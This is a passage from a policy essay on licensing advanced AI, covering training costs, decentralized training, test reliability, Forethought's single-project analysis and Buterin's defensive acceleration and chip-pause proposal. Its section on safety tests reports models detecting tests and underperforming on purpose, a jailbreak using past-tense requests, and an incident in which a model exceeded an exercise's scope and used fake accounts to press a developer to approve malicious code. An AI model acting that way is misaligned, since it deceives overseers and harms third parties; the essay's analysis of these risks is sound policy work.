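Since then, staying at the frontier has become much more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes the cost of serving customers. The cost of single training runs has risen less steeply. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to show that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

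The final training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth of it going to the final runs for its released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. A competitor that knows which ideas worked can skip some of this. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable years. By Denain and Wu's percentages, the two companies' final runs came to about $32 million and $27 million. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, but these sums are small compared with what leading developers spend.

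According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch puts it at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven. Narayanan and Kapoor's "few years" therefore looks too long for a licence that binds only American companies.

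MiniMax and Z.ai rent most of their computing from other companies, so the Chinese government could easily find their training runs if it wanted to. These figures therefore don't show that training is hard to detect. An American licence does not reach the two companies because they are in China, and more surveillance of Americans would not change that.

### Training over the internet

Howard's idea has turned out to be technically sound. In a data centre, thousands of chips exchange results after every step of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years. Developers get around this by having each machine work alone for many steps before it shares its results, and by compressing what it sends. They can also split a model so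 that each machine holds only a slice. These methods waste some computing. In one set of tests, using eight groups of machines instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

Pluralis-8B is the closest thing to Howard's army of gamers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that they trained it in 40 days with 330 contributing machines. Most were consumer graphics cards connected over the internet, and their owners could join or leave at any time. The run was 63% as efficient as one in a data centre. No participant held the complete weights, so a law that licenses whoever holds them would be hard to apply.

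Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a much larger model, which performs about as well on standard tests as Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023. At most 20 participants contributed at once, and each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 server chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says that renting those chips costs about $50 an hour and that almost no one can join on such terms. Cruz's own project split an even larger model among 48 single chips in five data centres, but it was only meant to show that the system worked, and it stopped after two days because of the cost.

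Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. This gives a rough comparison with the threshold:

| Training run | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |
| Folding@home at its peak, if used for AI for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/5 |
| Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 times |

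Pluralis would have needed about 1.3 million contributors to reach the threshold in 40 days, even if it lost no efficiency as it grew. A project of that size would have to recruit in public, and it would probably have organisers whom officials could approach without entering anyone's home. A single program admitted every machine in the Pluralis run, but someone could operate such a program from abroad.

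### How much surveillance each kind of licence needs

If a licence covers only the frontier, and officials keep raising the threshold to match, they need to monitor only a few companies and perhaps a few dozen sites. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. A developer may divide a training run among several sites, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run spread over a dozen, but a dozen enormous buildings are no easier to hide than one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) rightly treats such runs separately from volunteer projects on the internet. Regular inspections and reports from the operators should be enough, without any monitoring of personal computers. On the evidence so far, Howard's objection fails for licences of this kind.

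A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations requires more monitoring. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed it by 2030, so officials would need reports from most large data centres and a reliable register of chips. Volunteer projects could also reach the threshold. The computing used by the largest of these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate one would pass 10²⁶ operations around the start of 2028. The leading companies' runs grow about fivefold a year and would by then use nearly 300 times as much computing. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer projects will catch up this decade. Their growth may already have slowed, since Covenant-72B was no bigger than the top of the range that Epoch gave for earlier runs.

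Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a licence for a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. If the cost of matching a 2024 model at the 10²⁶ threshold falls as the forecast in *Certified Safe* suggests, and chips still rent for $2 an hour, the training run shrinks like this:

| Cost of the run | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| $150 million (2024) | 35,000 |
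| $1 million (by 2028) | 230 |
| $100,000 (before 2030) | 23 |

A university laboratory might rent 23 chips for three months without raising suspicion. To catch an unlicensed developer doing the same, officials would need to know what nearly every small customer of every data centre was computing, in every country that rents out chips. They could instead stop requiring a licence for a given level of AI ability once it became cheap to develop. The licence would then only have delayed the spread of that ability, and the licence's value would depend on how people used the extra time.

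A ban on possessing certain model weights would reach personal computers soonest. Officials could enforce it against companies and large websites with ordinary legal orders. To enforce it against individuals, they would have to search private drives for files that people can rename, encrypt or keep offline. If the ban covered models that run on a home graphics card, those searches would have to start now.

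## Whether the safety gains outweigh the concentration of power

Licensing may be worth having even if it concentrates power, as long as it prevents something worse. Its supporters want to stop people from using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems, AI systems from acting outside anyone's control, and companies from neglecting safety because their rivals do. Nobody has measured how much a licence would reduce any of these dangers. The best available evidence comes from other industries that need prior approval and from how well today's safety tests work.

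### What prior approval could prevent

A licence to release a model guards against misuse by making the developer fix or restrict the model before the public can use it. Some companies already do this voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and drawing on more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. A licence would therefore add the most protection where a developer would otherwise skip such tests or ignore the results.

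Against loss of control, a licence for training or internal use would do more, since staff use a model before its release.

Racing between companies is probably the best reason to prefer a licence to voluntary promises. A company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor. If every company has to pass the same tests, none of them loses customers to another by being careful. But they could still lose customers to foreign competitors outside the licensing system.

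Aviation and medicine show that prior approval can work. According to *Certified Safe*, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. In 1960, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which harmed thousands of babies abroad but very few in the United States. Kelsey didn't yet know about the birth defects and refused because she thought the evidence of safety was too weak. Her freedom to refuse without proof of a specific danger protected the public, but critics of AI licensing don't want officials to have that freedom.

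The aviation figure leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane even though a single faulty sensor could cause its new flight-control software to push the nose down. After the crashes, regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA did not catch the fault before approving the plane, but regulators' power to withdraw approval may well have prevented a third crash. An AI regulator could learn from failures in the same way only if the early failures were small enough to recover from.

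### How far officials can trust safety tests

Aircraft inspectors know much more about how planes fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail. Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for AI models, and even with one, officials would have to establish that a particular model met them. Salvador rates this problem as "deep", meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without a lot more work on it.

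He also recalls Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company put software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. It admitted this in 2015, after an employee disobeyed instructions and told regulators. An AI model can produce similarly misleading test results without any fraud by its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have scored below their true ability in experiments.

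Tests can mislead even if a model behaves the same way in testing and in use. In one study the report describes, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests. Another group got past safeguards by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says that governments with very different approaches to AI regulation increasingly agree that current tests are inadequate.

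Outside testers can still find serious problems. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were off. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

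A licensing body could have acted on that result. It would have found the results for newer models harder to interpret. Those models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested. An official would want to approve a model if better training explained its behavior, but might want to refuse it if the explanation was that it had detected the test.

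METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's safety report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. METR was reassured partly by evidence that appeared only after release, including the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field. A licensing body that has to decide before release wouldn't have such evidence.

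In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous, rather than that training or safeguards had made them safe. That reason will weaken as models improve. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

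In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If well-informed reviewers with good access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for deciding who needs a licence.

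In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its assessment may have missed hidden abilities or a model's awareness that it was being tested.

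Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A licensing body could use them to stop some dangerous models, but its approval of the others would not yet be strong evidence that they are safe. If people took that approval as a guarantee, they might use a dangerous model more freely than if it had not been licensed. On the other hand, companies that need approval would have a strong reason to pay for better tests. Little of what they learned would spread, though, under an approval system as secret as the American one of 2026.

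### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the most extreme form of concentration. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, compare a single project with several competing ones. They define centralizing as either merging all the projects or closing all but the leader, with substantial US government involvement.

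A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. This benefit may be smaller than it seems, because regulation could also slow a race between several companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might speed up American development, and a larger lead would give the United States more time to slow down later, when AI became most dangerous. But a large government project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by centralizing its own research or trying to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it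 politically difficult to pause.

Centralization would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would give spies fewer security systems to attack, and the government could give it the best protection available. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization would be more likely to stop minor thieves from stealing the model weights than to stop China, which has the resources and motivation for a major attack. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

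They are most confident about the effect on power. With one project, no competitor would have the expertise and motivation to expose wrongdoing, and there would be less commercial pressure to release good models to the public. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can give more attention to one developer than to each of ten. A well-designed project could let other companies sell access to its models, and it could give outsiders a way to check its power. But these safeguards would be policies that leaders could abandon, while a company with competitors has to keep serving customers to survive.

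Davidson and Hadshar find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They say they hadn't modelled the trade-off between the risks, and they put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could agree with them about racing and security and still prefer a single project.

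They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A monopoly run by a few friends of the president would be very different from a single project under strict public control.

### What carries over to licensing

Licensing may leave several developers in business, so Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion doesn't count directly against it. A supporter of licensing can also cite them, since they mention requiring a central body's approval to train much more capable AI as one way to stop several projects from neglecting safety.

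Licensing could provide most of the benefits of a single project. A licence can slow all domestic developers together and require each of them to protect its weights. It could also make the leading developer share some of its advantage. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to nearly its best models, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best. Effective computing is a measure that takes better algorithms into account.

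As long as several strong developers remain, customers have a choice and competitors can expose wrongdoing, but the shared licensing body would still make the developers somewhat less independent of the government. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

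Licensing could also reduce the American lead over China. If it set American developers back by three months without slowing Chinese ones, the average American lead would shrink from seven months to four. The United States would then have less time to slow down at a dangerous stage without losing its lead.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows what people have to disagree about to reach different conclusions. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that without licensing there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2% chance that a small group gains lasting control over everyone else. Licensing lowers the first figure to 4% but raises the second. It breaks even when

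fall in the chance of catastrophe = k × rise in the chance of lasting concentration

where k is how bad lasting concentration would be compared with the catastrophe. If they are equally bad, k is 1, and licensing breaks even when it raises the chance of concentration from 2% to 3%. If concentration is half as bad, k is 0.5, and the chance can rise to 4%. (The calculation assumes that only one of the two outcomes can happen, and it leaves out ordinary costs such as delayed medical research.)

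The fall from 5% to 4% means that licensing prevents one catastrophe in five. To do that, it must succeed at several stages. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models come from developers within the licensing system, tests catch half of those models, and acting on a bad result prevents the harm half the time. Licensing then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of catastrophes. If models can recognise tests and officials catch only a tenth of the dangerous models within the system, the share of catastrophes prevented falls to 4%.

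| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe | Break-even chance of concentration, if equally bad | Break-even chance, if half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% → 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Tests catch a tenth of dangerous models | 5% → 4.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Lower initial risk | 1% → 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Higher initial risk | 25% → 20% | 7% | 12% |
| Higher initial risk, and tests catch a tenth | 25% → 24% | 3% | 4% |

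Someone who thinks a catastrophe is quite likely but has little faith in tests gets the same answer as someone who thinks it much less likely but trusts the tests more. A high estimate of the danger justifies licensing only if there is also reason to think that licensing would work.

The answer also depends on how often a bad regulator leads to a lasting concentration of power. Suppose licensing creates a 10% chance of a corrupt or politically biased regulator. If one in ten such regulators helps someone gain permanent power, the chance of lasting concentration rises by one percentage point, which offsets the safety gains in the original example. If only one in 100 does, the chance rises by a tenth of a point, and the safety gains are much larger than the harm. If half do, the chance rises by five points, and licensing does far more harm than good.

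Some disagreements are about whether licensing would raise or lower the risks. It could make catastrophe more likely by giving people false confidence or shifting development to less careful countries. But if its audits uncover secretly loyal models, it could make a takeover less likely, whether by people or by AI. 80,000 Hours also points out that the risks affect each other. Having only one developer could reduce misuse and careless racing, but the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours considers the overall effect of concentration on other AI risks unclear.

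### The case for accepting the risk to power

People who think the danger from uncontrolled AI is high can argue that it makes little sense to protect the balance of power between companies, voters and governments if all of them could lose control to an AI. A human dictatorship would be terrible, but people living under it might survive and even be rich, since AI could produce great wealth. On this view, a lasting concentration of power is less bad than losing control to AI, and a licence that prevents even a modest share of such catastrophes justifies a considerable political risk.

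Supporters of licensing can add that voters and legislators can reform a bad regulator. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes, and it can also repeal AI licensing. But nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model or be sure of regaining control of an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere. Officials who wrongly refuse a safe model can approve it later. This is a good reason to start with a reversible restriction when the possible harm is permanent.

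The airline example is less reassuring about speed, because the controls lasted 40 years and AI could change the balance of power much faster. The argument also assumes that licensing reduces the risk substantially, and whether it does depends on the tests.

### The case that concentrated power may be permanent

Critics reply that reform depends on people outside the government having some power. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why advanced AI could take that power away. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting. Dictators eventually die, but a government run by AI could keep following one leader's wishes indefinitely. And if one government dominated the world, no foreign power could remove it. The Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, lost power only when Vietnam invaded.

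If this is right, a country may be unable to repeal its licensing system just when repeal matters most. An official with power over every developer could use that power to stay in office, and improved AI could make that official harder to remove each year. Irreversibility makes the worst outcome much worse without making it likely, because courts, elections, the army and other countries would all have to fail before a biased licensing body could lead to permanent rule. 80,000 Hours accepts that even seizing one powerful government would fall well short of controlling the world.

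Critics also warn that a single approved approach can fail everywhere at once. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when thousands of apps run on the same model, an attacker can use one weakness against all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one bad judgement could shut a person out of every job. A licensing body could cause this problem even with ten developers if it made them all use the same safety method. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, for example, the same faulty software went into every plane.

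Some of this danger exists without licensing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few models already support services in healthcare, finance and education, and that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. Variety, like the number of developers, helps most when other systems can make up for the one that fails. If a single uncontrolled model is enough to cause a catastrophe, requiring the best known safety method could be safer. But officials would have to know which method was best, and the tests available in 2026 weren't reliable enough to determine that.

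## Defensive acceleration as an alternative to licensing

Licensing protects people only if officials recognise a dangerous model and its developer obeys them. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims instead to make society harder to harm, so that a dangerous model does less damage whoever releases it. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that work without a central authority.

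### Why easy defence might keep a society free

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons a lot of power and settles major questions by referendum. He credits the country's survival partly to skilful politics and partly to its mountains, which make it hard to invade. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects that where attack is easy, people will face either constant danger or a protector who takes charge and never leaves.

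Geography is weak evidence for this. Denmark and the Netherlands are flat but free, while Afghanistan is mountainous and has no liberal government. His everyday examples are more convincing. Governments have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to punish people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. Similarly, the less damage an AI model can do, the weaker the case for letting officials decide who may build one.

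### What Buterin would build

In computer security, Buterin favours phones with a separate secure chip and programs that run inside a browser, where they can't read the rest of a computer's files. He also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove one fact without revealing others. For example, someone could prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. A website could then keep out fake accounts without learning its users' names.

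Against pandemics, he wants cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, and open-source vaccines that local factories could make within a month of an outbreak. His 2025 essay imagines an epidemic that ends because 60% of people take simple precautions in buildings that already filter their air. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would infect three others without filters or precautions, and that the precautions stop 60% of people from passing the disease on. With precautions alone, each case leads to 1.2 more, so the outbreak grows. If filters also halve transmission, each case leads to only 0.6 more and the outbreak dies out.

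Information defence covers disputes in which people can't easily agree on who the attacker is. Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices give a rough estimate of the odds.

Many of these projects would struggle to make money, because it is hard to charge for something that nobody controls. They need donors or public funds, and whoever distributes the money has some power over which technologies count as defensive. Buterin proposes asking human jurors narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given result. Competing AI models would extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other projects. This would spread out the decisions, but donors could still withdraw their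 money.

### How d/acc differs from racing ahead

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm and agrees that the FDA approves drugs too slowly. But he considers AI a special case because it might surpass people and even kill them all. He also doubts that the strongest country will always use its weapons well. Giving everyone powerful AI would not solve the problem on its own, because it would also give everyone a better weapon if attack stays easier than defence.

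He doesn't expect competition to keep AI developers in balance either. Ethereum's community used social pressure to prevent any one program from dominating its network, and reduced the leading program's share from above 70% to below 45%. But an AI that improved itself might pull ahead too quickly for that pressure to work.

Buterin objects to licensing on the grounds that people don't trust anyone with exclusive control of advanced AI. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather delay such AI by ten years or let one group monopolize it. A majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven polls. His respondents are hardly typical of the public, and a monopoly is much more extreme than a licence that several companies can hold. The polls show distrust of a monopoly, and a licensing system might or might not create one.

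### Who should pay when AI causes harm

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI could arrive within about three years, long before the world had built the defences he proposed. In January 2025 he therefore considered two forms of regulation. The milder one is liability, under which people harmed by AI could sue for damages. He prefers this to rules based on the cost of training, which he thinks go out of date quickly. DeepSeek V3, for example, cost only $6 million to train.

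| Who would be liable | What this would encourage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | AI tools that stay under the user's control | Many users couldn't pay for serious damage |
| Deployers, who offer a model as a service | Safeguards and monitoring on the service | People who run an open-weight model themselves have no deployer |
| Developers | Safer models before release | Other people can alter an open-weight model, so developers may keep their models closed |
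| Owners of equipment that an AI hacks | Better security for computers and laboratories | Victims of an attack may have to pay for its consequences |

Buterin thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives, since they decide how to use a model. He would also hold deployers and developers liable because they have more money and a lot of influence over a model's safety. Liability for hacked equipment is his most original suggestion, and it fits d/acc best because it would reward security even if the attacker were anonymous or abroad. It could also concentrate the market. A small clinic that feared a lawsuit might move its records to one of the largest cloud companies, much as websites kept their biggest suppliers after the GDPR took effect.

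He also suggests that the law could tie developers' duties to the control they keep over their models, so a developer that gave up control would have fewer duties. This would protect open-source programmers, but it could also encourage a company to publish a dangerous model's weights to escape responsibility for it.

Liability spreads discretion among many courts, and no official can delay a release. Its greatest weakness is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed most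 people.

Buterin accepts that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Licensing laws would probably exempt them too.

### A weekly signature for every AI chip

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of urgent safety work in an emergency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

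He describes one way to do this with cryptography. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI hardware, but not into home computers. Each week the component would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The hardware would run for another week only if all three had signed.

The signatures would not name a device, so the same three would work for every machine in the world. The signatories could stop all the hardware or none of it, so they couldn't switch off Anthropic's chips and spare OpenAI's. This would remove most of the bargaining power that officials had in the summer of 2026, because a company that flattered a signatory would face the same risk as one that sued it.

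If the largest possible training run shrank in proportion to available computing power, a 90% cut in that power would undo about 17 months of growth at the recent pace of fivefold a year, and a 99% cut would undo about 34 months. People could still run existing models on whatever hardware kept working. Defenders would lose most of their AI during the pause, so hospitals and banks might be easier to attack.

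The system would take time to set up, because existing chips don't have the component. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year and every new chip included the component, older chips would still make up more than 10% of the total for about two years and more than 1% for about four. If the critics are right that AI could become extremely dangerous within a few years, the system might not be ready in time for a pause.

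### Where power would remain

Each of the three signatories would have a veto over nearly all the world's AI. None could favour one company, but any of them could demand something from every government and company at once.

Requiring all three signatures to keep the chips running makes a pause easy to start. If each body independently had a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency, the chance that at least one would refuse to sign would be about 94%. If only two signatures were required, two bodies would have to refuse, and the chance would fall to about 65%. But if each body independently had a 2% chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified shutdown that year would be about 6% with three required signatures and about 0.1% with two.

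Chip makers would have less visible power. They could leave the component out of some chips or add a secret way around it, and the government of the country where they operate could order them to do either. Buterin hopes that random inspections would catch this, and he argues that exemptions are harder to slip into hardware than into a law. That seems true of chips already in use but is less true of chips that an army orders specially.

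A pause would also increase the benefit of cheating. Suppose an army secretly owns 1% of the world's computing power, and a pause shuts down 95% of the total but none of the army's. The army would then own 20% of the computing power still running.

The system also requires signatures that nobody can forge. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that American security agencies had issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and hacking. Eight technology companies and the government were urging a rapid move to new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A chip can last for years, so an attacker who broke the signature method built into it could keep it running through a pause.

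### Open models and a research commons

Howard prefers to regulate dangerous uses and leave development open, which gives officials less power than Buterin's pause would. Regulating uses fits well with biological defence. Buterin notes that someone can design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the material within five days. A government could require those laboratories to check their orders without controlling AI developers. This approach works less well against hackers, who don't need a laboratory or any other supplier that officials could supervise.

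A more basic problem with open release is that nobody can reverse it, so a developer that finds a flaw can't make people switch to a safer version. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. That could give people better choices, but an attacker would still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

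Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more limited proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He rejects openness at all costs and accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. He wants a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions access to frontier-scale computing, the best models and technical support. He wrote in 2026, soon after Anthropic had drawn criticism for a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when customers seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy, but Konwinski thought the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

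A commons would help most with the shortage of independent experts. Its researchers could check the safety claims of companies they don't work for, and a licensing body could hire from among them. Konwinski admits the commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes having less money would lead researchers to methods the companies overlook. His hope may be optimistic for research that needs enormous experiments, but testing a finished model costs much less than training one.

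The commons would also need someone to decide which scientists got computing time and what they could publish. If one government provided most of the funding, it could apply the kind of pressure that critics fear from a licensing body. Several funders with separate budgets would reduce that danger.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

D/acc assumes that people can speed up defence more than attack. This is difficult in software, because defenders and attackers can use the same model to find the same flaw. The outcome depends on who finds it first and how quickly they act.

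Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders find and fix a share p of them, and attackers independently find half. The chance that attackers have at least one flaw that nobody has fixed is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − p))¹⁰⁰

| Share of flaws that defenders fix | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

Fixing flaws therefore gives the program little protection until nearly all of them are fixed. AI could eventually make software much safer but leave a dangerous period before then. The calculation overstates the danger if defenders get the same model before attackers do, because they will tend to find the flaws that attackers would have found. It also assumes that any single flaw is enough for an attack, but an attacker may need several to do serious damage if the program runs in isolation from the rest of the computer,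 as Buterin recommends.

The extra disclosures from Project Glasswing firms don't seem to have led to more attacks, which is moderately encouraging for defenders with early access. But the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from published fixes, so a fix can help attackers until users install it. Finding flaws is getting easier for both sides, so delays in installing fixes matter more. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital scanner may run the same software for years.

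Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so defenders with the best models have roughly that long before anyone can download something similar. Mowshowitz warns that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models didn't have a large lead.

Awkwardly for d/acc, its best evidence comes from a programme in which one company decided who could defend themselves first. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that protecting critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. He has a point, since a small water company is unlikely to be on a list of a few dozen partners. Giving many more defenders early access would help them, but each addition would increase the chance of a leak.

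Biology looks worse for defenders. Even if a vaccine arrived within a month, as Buterin hopes, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so clean air and monitoring would have to be in place beforehand. Buterin is encouraged by the reduction of smog and the repair of the ozone layer, where newer technology fixed problems that older technology had caused. But those problems built up over decades, so people had time to respond, which they might not have with an engineered disease or an AI beyond human control.

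### Buterin's views in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as the case for advancing AI as fast as possible and d/acc as the case for more care, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to Coinlive, Buterin said artificial general intelligence would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he wasn't sure humanity could choose the slower path.

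In his 2023 essay, he warned that delaying technology by even a decade would be very harmful, though he already made an exception for AI. By 2025 he was considering a pause of one or two years, and in the debate he accepted a delay of four years. He seems to have become more willing to slow AI down, but he still had doubts about who could be trusted to do it.

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended what he called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of less careful ones, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) replied that this amounts to much the same plan as a nationalist race for dominance, because both rely on the leaders being the good side. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that Buterin expected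 several companies with the same plan to see one another as threats and end up in an arms race.

In the essay, he also expressed sympathy for developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that he sees published weights as a way to reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools, alongside cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. In January 2025, he had expected the most powerful models to stay closed and complained that many supporters of decentralized AI paid too little attention to defence.

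Support for open weights is hard to combine with his emergency pause. The pause would exempt home computers, so anyone who had already downloaded a model small enough to run on one could keep using it after the data centres stopped.

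## Licensing bodies designed to be accountable

Buterin would limit officials by giving them a single switch that stops every chip or none. Most people who want strict AI rules take the more conventional approach of writing limits on officials into the law that gives them power. Examples include three American proposals from advocacy groups that consider advanced AI a serious danger. Congress has enacted none of them.

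### Permits, licences and binding standards

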